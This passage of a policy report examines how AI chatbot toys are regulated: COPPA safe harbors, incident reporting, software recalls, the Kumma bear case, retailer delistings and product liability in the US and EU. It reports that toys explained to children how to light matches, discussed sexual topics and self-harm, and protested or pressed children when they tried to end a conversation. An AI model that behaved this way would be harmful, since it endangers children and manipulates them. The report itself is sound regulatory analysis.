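COPPA lets private bodies do some of the checking for compliance. An industry group or other organization can ask the FTC to approve its own guidelines, which must protect children at least about as well as the COPPA rule does. A company that joins the resulting program and follows its guidelines counts as complying with COPPA. The program must review each member's privacy and security practices at least once a year and discipline members that break the guidelines. The 2025 amendments also require programs to publish lists of their members and certified services, and to send the FTC an annual report with members' disciplinary records and relevant consumer complaints.

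Review by a COPPA safe harbor program resembles the certification that toy laboratories provide, but it is voluntary, and a company can start selling before it joins. Like a notified body, a program usually depends on fees from the companies it reviews, though its reports to the FTC should make leniency riskier.

The Children's Advertising Review Unit runs one of these programs. BBB National Programs' *Reminder*, a notice about the amended rule, advises readers to look for the safe harbor seal to confirm that a product complies with COPPA. That description is accurate, but a parent who sees the seal on a talking bear may reasonably think someone has checked whether the bear is safe. The annual review covers privacy and security, so a program could properly certify a bear that asked for consent, encrypted its recordings and deleted them on time, even if it also told a four-year-old how to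 light a match. If the child's parents complained about the matches, the program would not have to pass the complaint on, because it did not concern a breach of the privacy guidelines.

A better seal would say plainly on the box that nobody has checked the toy's conversations. Nothing in the rule requires that wording.

### Where COPPA stops

COPPA does not regulate what a toy says. The FTC could still reach some conversations through the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, it could argue that advertising the Contixo cat for "safe roleplay" deceived parents, without writing a standard for conversation. The senators' letter suggests a similar case against sellers who claim educational benefits without evidence. But such a case depends on what the company promised, so a cautious seller can reduce its risk by promising less.

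The second boundary is age. COPPA protects only children under 13, while California's ban covers toys for children under 16. Thirteen may be a reasonable age limit for consent to data collection, but it is a poor guide to who might become too attached to a chatbot.

COPPA gives parents no right to sue, so a parent whose child's chats were on Bondu's page would need some other legal ground for a lawsuit. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce COPPA, but if neither takes up a complaint, the rule goes unenforced.

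### Do conduct rules suit products that change?

Conduct rules avoid the main weakness of a certificate, which is that it covers only one version of a product. For every version of a talking bear, COPPA requires the company to notify parents, get their consent, and keep the data safe. The same rules apply to a phone app with a cartoon bear on the screen. They also do not delay a good product or a repair.

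COPPA violations can also be proved with simpler evidence. Once investigators understood how Apitor's app worked, they could show that it sent locations to JPush without a parent's consent on any phone with location sharing turned on. They didn't need thousands of test conversations. A conduct rule against dangerous replies would be harder to enforce, because a toy bear might give such a reply once in 10,000 conversations and the regulator would have to decide whether that was a violation or bad luck. Rules about fixed features, such as whether a toy begs a child to stay, would be closer to COPPA in how easily violations could be proved.

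The FTC can also adjust its enforcement fairly quickly when a rule fits badly. A service that scans visitors' faces to check whether they are children may collect a child's data without consent. The FTC declined to add an exception for this to the 2025 rule. Instead, it issued a policy statement in February 2026 limiting enforcement against some services that check ages, according to Finnegan.

The argument against relying on conduct rules is that violations may go unnoticed for years. Suppose a toymaker can earn an extra $50,000 by ignoring the rules, and the penalty if caught is $500,000. The threat deters the company only if it expects at least a 10% chance of getting caught. If it knows it could never pay, as Apitor could not, the penalty hardly deters it. An order would still require it to delete data and file reports for years, but a small seller abroad can close and start again under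 another name.

The FTC brings few COPPA cases compared with the number of apps and toys that children use. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Recent FTC Enforcement Actions Reveal* discusses three from 2025: Disney, Apitor and the company behind Sendit, an anonymous messaging app. In the Sendit case, the FTC sued the chief executive as well as the company, which makes it harder for the executive to escape a penalty by letting the business fail. A case against one company may also lead a large company to change its own practices. When enforcement of the amended rule began, Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids' Privacy Update* (2026) reported that companies expected closer scrutiny of their privacy policies and suppliers.

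Conduct rules probably work best on companies like Disney and Amazon, which have money, a reputation and lawyers who read FTC orders. Many AI toys come from small firms with none of these. Legislators could make the rules more effective against foreign sellers by requiring them to name a US representative and post a bond before they sell, so that there would be someone to sue and money to collect. This would add a small premarket requirement to COPPA without requiring toys to be tested.

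## Monitoring, incident reports and recalls after sale

Under COPPA, the government can penalize a toymaker for mishandling what a child says to a toy, but the law does not require anyone to monitor what the toy says back. Monitoring those replies and acting on them is a matter for post-market safety law.

People often confuse a maker's monitoring, official market surveillance and corrective action. A maker monitors its product by reading complaints, retesting samples and watching how it performs in use. In market surveillance, public authorities buy products, inspect shipments and demand documents. Corrective action is what a company does about a dangerous product, such as adding a warning, stopping sales or recalling units that people already own. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, FoloToy corrected its Kumma bear after a consumer group found the fault, with no authority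 involved.

### What a company must report in the United States

US law relies heavily on companies reporting their own products. According to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of receiving information that reasonably supports any of these conclusions:

- the product breaks a safety rule that the agency enforces;
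- it has a defect that could create a substantial product hazard;
- it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

A company that isn't sure whether it must report a problem may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. Companies must also report certain choking incidents involving children.

If the agency's staff make a preliminary finding that a defect creates a substantial risk, they rate the hazard A, B or C by how likely and how severe the harm is, and negotiate a remedy with the company. A company can avoid that finding by reporting early and recalling the product promptly under the Fast Track program.

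The maximum penalty for late reporting is $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. According to Chambers, in early 2026 the agency imposed penalties of $14.15 million on a maker of cleaning products contaminated with bacteria and $11.5 million on a bicycle company with defective cranksets. Both companies had failed to report what they knew.

The duty to report also applies to shops and importers, so they must report even if a foreign maker does not. Whether it applies to online marketplaces is disputed. The CPSC decided in 2024 that Amazon is a distributor of the goods it stores and ships for other sellers, and Amazon sued in 2025 to overturn the decision.

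These rules work well when a talking bear's battery overheats but hardly at all when the bear explains how to light a match, because the agency only addresses physical injuries that a product causes fairly directly. The rules also depend on the company knowing about the hazard. The statute presumes that a company knows what a reasonable one would have learned by taking due care, which should discourage deliberate ignorance, but no regulator has said whether due care includes reading a toy's conversations.

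### What EU law requires now and from 2028

Two EU laws already apply to a chatbot bear on sale. Where the toy's risks make it appropriate, the 2009 toy directive requires the maker to test samples and keep a register of complaints. If the maker has reason to believe a toy presents a risk, it must inform national authorities immediately. The general product safety regulation, which has applied to sellers since December 13, 2024, adds a duty to report accidents that kill someone or seriously affect their health.

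The same regulation requires a company recalling a product to contact affected buyers directly if it can identify them, and normally to offer them a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The recall notice may not use words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", which make a danger sound smaller.

National authorities can buy toys under a cover identity and demand access to the software inside them, so any of them could test a toy as PIRG tested Kumma. When an authority acts against a product that poses a serious risk, it alerts the others through Safety Gate, which also publishes the alerts. An online marketplace has two working days to comply with an order to remove a dangerous product.

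Article 72 of the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how each system performs throughout its life, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The article is written on the assumption that deployers will supply much of this data. Parents don't count as deployers, so a toymaker will have to find other sources.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a child got badly burned after following a talking bear's instructions for lighting a match, the word "indirectly" would make it hard for the maker to argue that the incident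 didn't count because the match caused the burn.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Does it cover what a chatbot bear says? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hazard report | A rule violation, a possible substantial hazard or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after up to ten working days of investigation | Doubtful, because of the agency's view of its powers |
| EU accident report | Death or a serious effect on someone's health | Without undue delay | Yes, if the conversation led to such harm |
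| AI Act, ordinary serious incident | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after the provider learns of it | If the chatbot is high-risk |
| AI Act, death | A death that the system caused or may have caused | 10 days | If the chatbot is high-risk |
| AI Act, widespread infringement | A breach that harms people across several countries | 2 days | If the chatbot is high-risk |

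These deadlines are the latest dates allowed. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm.

Articles 72 and 73 took effect in August 2026, but the rule that could make a toy's chatbot high-risk does not apply until August 2, 2028. Even then, neither article will cover a toy model already on sale unless its maker significantly changes the AI's design.

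Neither the accident report nor Article 73 covers a near miss. If a toy bear tells a child about matches and the child does nothing with the information, no incident has occurred. US medical device rules are stricter. Chambers notes that manufacturers must report within 30 days any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The AI Act will require the maker of a high-risk toy to tell the authorities once it knows the toy presents a risk, but it sets no fixed number of days for doing so.

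### What a recall means for software

An ordinary recall, such as one for lead paint, works only if owners see the notice, find the toy and send it back, and many never do. When a talking bear's AI runs on the toymaker's servers, a repair there reaches every connected bear without the owners' help. A bear that isn't connected can't talk, so nobody can keep using the dangerous old version.

An update can spread a new fault just as quickly. The 50,000 bears in the earlier example hold about 143,000 conversations a day. If an update raises the rate of serious failures to one in 100 conversations, about 1,400 will occur on the first day. If the company sends the update to 500 bears first, about 14 will occur, which is enough for it to notice the problem and stop the release if it is monitoring for failures. Staged releases are an inexpensive precaution, though urgent repairs should probably skip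 them.

When a company repairs a toy without telling buyers, parents don't learn about the fault or what the toy may have told their child last month, so they have no reason to ask about it or hide the matches. They also lose the chance of a refund. Other companies that use the same model don't learn about the fault either.

A repair can also destroy evidence, because once a company has replaced the model, nobody outside it can reproduce the failure. Article 73 partly addresses this by requiring a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company could comply by sending a message and saving a copy of the old version, so the requirement need not delay an urgent fix.

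When a toy's faults can't be repaired, the equivalent of a recall is to turn off its service. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system, but it refers to systems supplied to deployers, which leaves out toys in homes. Turning off a toy's servers reaches every unit, which is rare in a physical recall. But a family that paid $99 for a talking bear would have a toy that no longer talks, so a fair shutdown would need to include a refund.

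### The Kumma case from report to retest

PIRG published its findings about Kumma on November 13, 2025, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy's 'Kumma' AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later without disclosing the terms, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a repost of a December news article.

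FoloToy suspended sales of Kumma and its other AI toys during its audit. Fox News reported that the bear was back in the company's online store a week later. FoloToy said it had spent the week testing, had strengthened its content filters and had sent new safety rules to the toys through its cloud system. It also said it was the only one of the three AI toy startups in PIRG's review to suspend sales of all its products, at the height of the Christmas season.

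FoloToy withdrew, audited and relaunched its toys in under ten working days, the time an American company may take to decide whether a fault needs reporting. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Fox News that a week seemed fast for such significant changes, and that her team would test the bear, Kumma, again. In December PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. The improvement persisted in the 2026 tests, even in longer chats.

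FoloToy's response, which some headlines called a recall, was closer to a pause in sales combined with a remote repair. The measures FoloToy described to Fox News did not include refunds or a notice to families who already owned the bear.

Hinduja cites the quick repair as evidence that public testing works, and thinks a firm like FoloToy would probably respond just as well to enforceable rules. FoloToy deserves credit for stopping sales of toys that PIRG had not criticized. But the repair and the halt in sales depended on PIRG choosing to buy that bear and talk to it for an hour. PIRG tested four AI toys in 2025 and seven in 2026.

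OpenAI's action reached only the customer that PIRG had named. The following week, according to Landymore's *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears*, Amazon still offered other bears that their sellers advertised as running on OpenAI's models. A supplier can cut off a toymaker faster than a court can, and it sees the traffic from every toy that uses its model. But so far it has no legal duty to tell a safety authority what it finds, and the toymaker can switch to another supplier, as FoloToy did.

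### How retailers responded in late 2026

A year later, in mid-November 2026, retailers took the lead. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to drop the Contixo cat after NBC News contacted them, though Amazon kept selling it for a time. PIRG's new report then prompted Amazon, Walmart and Macy's to pull the toys it had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). These included the Alilo bunny, whose maker had promised a review the previous December.

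On November 23 more than 150 child advocacy groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys. By December 2 Amazon had removed most AI chatbot toys for children and announced that brands must get its approval before selling any. WSB-TV's *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026) reported that Amazon would pull all AI toys until they were proven safe, but in its statement to the station the company promised only to require approval. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once that state's ban begins.

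| Step | What prompted it | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, 2025 | PIRG's tests | Model supplier |
| Kumma's withdrawal and repair, 2025 | PIRG's tests | Toymaker |
| Removal of the Contixo cat, 2026 | NBC News's tests | Retailers |
| Removal of the Alilo bunny, 2026 | PIRG's tests | Retailers |
| Amazon's approval rule, 2026 | The tests and the advocacy groups' letter | Retailer |

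No public authority took or prompted any of these steps.

Amazon has disclosed some of its criteria for AI toys. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that toys must offer an experience suitable for children, comply with privacy laws, obtain parental consent where the law requires it, and let parents control a child's activity and data. *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (TechSpot, 2026) also lists content filtering and a way for parents to review and delete the data. It reports that Amazon normally reserves such screening for products like fire extinguishers, car tires and life jackets, whose sellers may have to carry extra liability insurance or submit to outside or continuing tests.

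Amazon can check most of the AI toy criteria by looking at the toy's app. "Content filtering" is the only criterion that covers what the toy says, and Kumma had some filtering in 2025. Amazon has not said how many conversations a tester must hold, what failure rate it would accept, or whether a brand loses its approval when it changes AI models.

Amazon's earlier checks did not catch the problem. Since September 3, 2025, every children's toy in its US and Canadian stores has needed yearly testing or a document check by an approved testing organization (Michelle_Amazon, *Toy Sellers Alert*, 2025). PIRG still bought six of its seven AI toys on Amazon in 2026. The yearly checks cover existing safety standards, none of which has a test for conversation. Walmart told *Newsweek* that it blocks AI toys for children that don't meet its certification requirements, but it too had to withdraw toys after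 others tested them.

A removal is also weak evidence about the safety of a particular toy. According to Fairplay, Amazon delisted Miko's robots, although Miko told Giella that PIRG's 2026 report had named Miko the platform with the most consistent guardrails. Giella also reports that PIRG found the Miko 3 less likely than before to protest when a user ended a conversation.

Delisting the bunnies stops further sales but does nothing about those already in children's bedrooms. Amazon knows who bought each one and where it was sent, so it could write to every buyer within a day. EU recall rules would require such direct notice, but in the United States a shop that only stops selling a product has no such duty.

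### Why a harmful conversation leaves no record

When a child chokes on a teddy bear's eye and goes to a hospital, the injury can reach the CPSC through emergency room records. When an AI bear tells a three-year-old where the knives are, the child is unlikely to report it and may not know anything was wrong. A parent who overhears may complain to the shop or write a review. Otherwise, the only record is on the company's servers.

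A toy's failure may be hard to recognize even in a transcript. Hinduja recounts that in the Cambridge study, a three-year-old told a toy "I'm sad", and the toy misheard, cheerfully described itself and invited a new topic. A program that searched the logs for knives, sex or violence would have missed this exchange. It would have been more likely to catch the unprompted reply about self-harm that an AI teddy gave, according to a BBC investigation cited by Constantin. The seller offered that teddy in the UK for three-year-olds.

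Someone therefore has to read the logs, but storing them is risky, as Bondu's exposed web page showed. COPPA also limits how long a company may keep them. In a December 2025 letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, senators warned that criminals seek out recordings of children's voices and cited an FBI warning about connected toys.

Parents may not know whether logs exist. Santa Clara University quotes PIRG's finding that FoloToy published no fine print on what data its toys collect or what it does with that data, so it is unclear whether FoloToy could have found Kumma's failures in its own records.

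The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. The logs must record events that help identify risks, but the Act does not require full transcripts, so a maker could log that a filter blocked a reply without storing what the child said.

### How to monitor without keeping everything

Reading transcripts at random would be slow and intrusive. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a serious failure, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 conversations, nearly all harmless, for each failure found.

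A program can narrow the search, but people would still have to check the conversations it flags. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Each week it would flag 90 real failures and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At a minute each, checking them would take about 170 hours, roughly four full-time jobs, and strangers would read all those harmless conversations between children and their toys. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the work to about 18 hours a week, and about one flag in twelve would be correct.

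The company could run this program as the child talks, keep only the flagged passages with names removed, and delete the rest immediately. That would make a leak like Bondu's far smaller. But a company that uses its ordinary safety filter as the monitor will learn almost nothing, because the filter would already have blocked any reply it recognized as dangerous. The monitor has to be a different system, preferably a slower and more capable one, and that costs money for every conversation. Deleting the other passages also means that nobody can search old chats for a kind of failure they hadn't thought of.

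A company could keep even less, such as a weekly count of flagged replies for each version of the model. The counts would contain almost no information about any child, and the company could use them to see quickly whether an update had made the toy worse. But nobody outside the company could check them, and an engineer trying to repair the toy needs to read what was said. Keeping only the toy's half of each conversation is a compromise, though a friendly toy tends to repeat what it hears, including the names of pets, schools and siblings.

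Parents could do some of the monitoring. In Hinduja's example, a toy shows parents each transcript and deletes it after 90 days. At 20 conversations a week, the server would hold about 260 transcripts per child at any time, far fewer than a permanent archive but still enough to reveal a lot if stolen. An app could also include a button that sends a passage to the company and, with the parent's permission, to a regulator. Few parents will read 20 transcripts a week, though, and those who do will mostly be parents who already pay attention. An older child may also reasonably object to a parent reading everything the child tells a toy.

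A panel of volunteers would confine the loss of privacy to families who had agreed to it. If 500 families let the company keep every conversation for three weeks, it would have 30,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. The company would have to pay the families and repeat the panel after each major change of model. Volunteers may differ from other families, and children may speak differently if they know someone is listening. A panel also could not find failures much rarer than one in 10,000, which a company can catch only by monitoring all its toys.

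However a company monitors its toys, it can keep the findings to itself unless the law requires a report. A duty modeled on the US rule for medical device malfunctions would require a toymaker to report a seriously dangerous reply even if it hurt no one. The report could give the toy, the model version, the type of failure and the repair, and leave out the child's words. But companies that monitored well would report the most failures and look the worst, which would discourage monitoring. The law would therefore also have to require a minimum level of monitoring, and the regulator would have to publish failures as a rate per conversation rather than as a total.

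## Liability for harm

Monitoring and recalls can protect other children, but a family whose child has already been hurt by a toy normally has to sue for compensation. The main basis for such a suit is product liability, the law that makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. A claimant has to show that the item was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of damage the law recognizes. Strict product liability applies even to a company that took all reasonable care.

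Courts developed product liability rules for cases like exploding bottles and faulty cars. Suppose instead that a four-year-old asks a talking toy bear about matches, the bear explains how to strike one, and the child burns a hand.

### Three kinds of defect

US law recognizes manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn. Sharkey traces how courts came to treat them differently.

A manufacturing defect makes one unit worse than the maker's own design, like a hairline crack that makes a soda bottle explode. Liability for these defects is strict because the maker is better placed to test, can spread the cost through prices or insurance, and holds the evidence of what went wrong in the factory. AI toy bears of the same model usually use the same software, so no single bear has a flaw that the others lack. A family suing over harm could still argue that a bear instructed to avoid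 the subject of matches departs from its design whenever it discusses them. The reasons for strict liability fit this argument quite well, because a parent can't inspect a language model any more than a bottling plant. The company would reply that some random variation is part of the design, and a court would probably agree.

A design defect is a danger in the design itself. Most US courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and some require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative. A family suing over Kumma as FoloToy sold it in 2025 could point to Curio's rocket, which did much better in the same tests. The family normally could not use FoloToy's own repair to prove the defect, because the federal rules of evidence exclude later safety measures for that purpose to avoid discouraging companies from making them. Rare failures are harder to sue over. If a bear gives one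 dangerous reply in 10,000 conversations, the family needs an expert to show that a different filter would have caught that reply without making the toy useless.

The third kind is a failure to warn of a risk that buyers wouldn't notice. For a toy, this depends mainly on whether the company told the parents. The duty can continue after sale if the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk. A company that silently repairs a bear through its servers could therefore still be liable for not telling parents what the old version had been saying to their children.

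Damage and causation are easiest to prove for the burn, a physical injury that a doctor can record. The company would argue that the child struck the match and a parent left it within reach. A jury could still find that a burn is the foreseeable result of teaching a four-year-old to light matches, though many states would reduce the award if the parent was careless. A child who heard sexual talk from a toy bear and had nightmares would have a much weaker claim, because US courts have traditionally limited compensation for emotional harm without physical injury.

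### The new EU directive

The EU has had liability without fault for defective products since a 1985 directive. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A correction moved that date forward by a day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey. The date applies to each individual toy, so the new directive covers a bear from an old range if the maker first supplies it after that day. A bear already supplied by then stays under the 1985 rules, although a software update that substantially modifies it could arguably make it a new product.

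Liability law now expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The AI Act's distinction between a chatbot in a toy bear and the same chatbot in a phone app therefore doesn't matter for liability, and a child who burns a hand following the chatbot's advice has the same claim in either case.

However, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A toymaker would cite this case. The family could answer that a newspaper prints what somebody wrote, while the bear's software composes a reply for one child. It could also cite a recital under which a manufacturer that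 designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that behavior causes. The family has the better argument, but no court has settled the point under the new directive.

The EU uses one test of defectiveness instead of three. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including the foreseeable behavior of children, the needs of the intended users, and whether the product can keep learning after sale. An otherwise defective product is still defective if it carries a warning. A later improvement does not by itself prove that the old version was defective, but a court may consider a recall or a similar safety measure, so it could consider FoloToy's halt in sales.

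Compensation covers death, personal injury, damage to most property and loss of personal data. Personal injury now expressly includes damage to psychological health if it is medically recognized and certified and affects the person's general state of health. A child whom a doctor diagnosed with an anxiety disorder after months with a toy could claim, but a child who was merely upset or preferred the toy to other children could not. A leak of conversations like Bondu's would not qualify by itself, because privacy breaches fall under data protection law.

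Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected service within its control, and control lasts for as long as it can send updates. FoloToy could not blame a fault on its switch to a new chatbot, because it made the switch. Letting owners choose a model would not help it much either, since it offered those models as part of the toy. If a parent connected a general chatbot to an ordinary speaker inside a bear, the bear's maker would not be responsible for the chatbot merely because the connection was possible.

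### Easier proof

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it gets more help than under the old rules. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile summaries for this purpose, and the court can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form.

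Courts must presume that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

From August 2028, the second rule could matter a good deal for talking toys. If a bear with a high-risk chatbot lacked the logs required by the AI Act, or had not been tested as required, its manufacturer would start the case with a presumption against it. Until then, there are hardly any specific rules about conversation for a manufacturer to break.

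The court also presumes causation if the bear is defective and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from the defect. If proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The recitals cite the inner workings of an AI system as an example of something excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant doesn't have to explain them to show the difficulty. The company can rebut every presumption.

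A third party's carelessness does not reduce what the company owes the injured person. The parent who left the matches out seems to count as a third party in the child's claim, though the company might try to recover part of what it pays from the parent under national law.

### The defense that nobody could have known

Under the development risk defense, a company is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Some hazards of AI toys appear only in use, but that alone does not establish the defense, because the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone. A toymaker therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance or on the expense of testing.

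The defense should therefore fail for a bear like Kumma in 2025, whose faults a tester could find in an hour. For rarer failures, the outcome depends on how a court describes the defect. If the court describes it as a tendency to give occasional dangerous replies, the defense fails, because engineers have known about that tendency in language models for years. A court could instead describe the defect as one particular reply to an odd series of remarks. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that reply, and the defense would almost always succeed. The recital on unexpected behavior supports the broader description, which also makes more sense because the company chose a component whose replies it couldn't list in advance.

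The defense is strongest for slow harms such as attachment, because no study has yet measured them. It may weaken while the toy is still in use, because the directive refers to knowledge both at the time of sale and while the manufacturer still controls the product, and the recital explaining the defense mentions only the second. If researchers showed in 2029 that a feature harmed children, a company still running that feature on its servers in 2030 could hardly claim that the harm was undiscoverable. Although a company cannot benefit from its own ignorance alone, the whole industry could benefit if nobody did the research.

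Claimants have three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A child who played with the bear at four and developed a diagnosable condition at 16 might therefore still be in time to claim, but would need evidence linking the condition to the bear.

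Member states may drop the development risk defense for particular kinds of products. In June, Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, listed nine countries that had chosen to keep the defense, sometimes with exceptions, and one, Finland, that had not. The exceptions in the two law firms' surveys concern fields such as medicines and genetic engineering. A country could add an exception for AI toys, but it would have to notify the Commission and then wait up to six months.

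### How many countries are ready

The 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive. By August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had shown no public progress.

Germany scheduled its vote for October 8 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the Bundestag passed the law that week (governing coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The Netherlands and Slovakia were also heading for adoption in the autumn. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

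If a country has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a family there cannot rely on the directive directly against a toymaker. The country's courts have to read the old national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. The family might also sue the state for its delay, but that is a poor substitute for a claim against the company.

Some harms fall outside the directive, including discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial loss. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove that a company's fault in handling AI had caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the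 parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving such rules. A Green MEP in that debate said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important American ruling came in a lawsuit over Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy, began using the app soon after he turned 14 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

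In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) granted the defendants' motions to dismiss only in part. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about its own defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions it conveyed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

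The distinction between the app and its ideas is hard to apply. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app. A single cruel sentence looks more like expression, but the claimant can call it the result of a missing filter. In a case about a talking bear, the claimant's lawyers would therefore do best to attack features, such as sessions without a time limit or a page that offers untested models. The bear is plainly a product, so the toymaker could only argue that the harm came from its words. American courts have accepted that argument for books. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became gravely ill after picking mushrooms using its encyclopedia.

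The law professor Eric Goldman was skeptical of the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he predicted that it would encourage more suits. He thought such early wins might give claimants false hope or, at the other extreme, that the suits might destroy the AI industry.

Neither has happened, because the case ended first. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and the judge dismissed the suit. They had 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, according to ABC17 News. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges may follow it or ignore it.

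### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging among other things that ChatGPT was defectively designed. OpenAI responded that Adam had misused the product and broken its terms of use. This defense would hardly help a company that sells a teddy bear with a built-in chatbot for three-year-olds, because children that young can't read the terms or be held responsible for breaking them.

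Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. If the states' cases succeed, they could lead to public orders that bind the company's conduct, which a private settlement seldom does.

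### Two California statutes

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers a toymaker that rents its model, because it uses the system even if it did not build it. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame the claimant's carelessness. Strict product liability never depended on intent, so AB 316 mostly removes an argument that might have confused a jury.

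SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a published protocol for handling talk of suicide. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

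This spares a claimant from proving a design defect, but only if one of the listed duties was broken. A bear that explained how to strike a match would not break any of them, and even Kumma's explicit explanations might not count as telling a child to do something. SB 243 will still matter once California's toy ban begins, because the ban does not clearly cover bears that families already own.

### Toymaker, model company or shop

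A family can often sue several companies over one bear.

| Company | EU directive | US state law |
|---|---|---|
| Toymaker | Liable for the whole toy, including a chatbot it built in | Liable for the toy, and sometimes for risks from parts that others make |
| Model company | Liable if a defect in its model made the toy defective | Possibly liable as the maker of a defective component |
| Importer | Liable if the maker is outside the EU | Usually liable as part of the chain of sale |
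| Shop | Liable if it cannot name a responsible EU company, or its own supplier, within a month | Liable in many states, with exceptions |
| Online marketplace | Liable like a shop, but only if buyers would think it was the seller or controlled the seller | Courts disagree |

In the EU, if the toymaker and the model company are both responsible for the harm, each is liable for the full amount, and no contract can take away the child's right to claim it from either. The two companies can then dispute how to divide the cost. The model company has a defense if the fault lay in the toy's design or in the toymaker's instructions. OpenAI could use this defense against a claim over Kumma, since FoloToy chose the audience and wrote the bear's instructions. The defense would be weaker if the model had failed to follow a clear instruction not to discuss matches.

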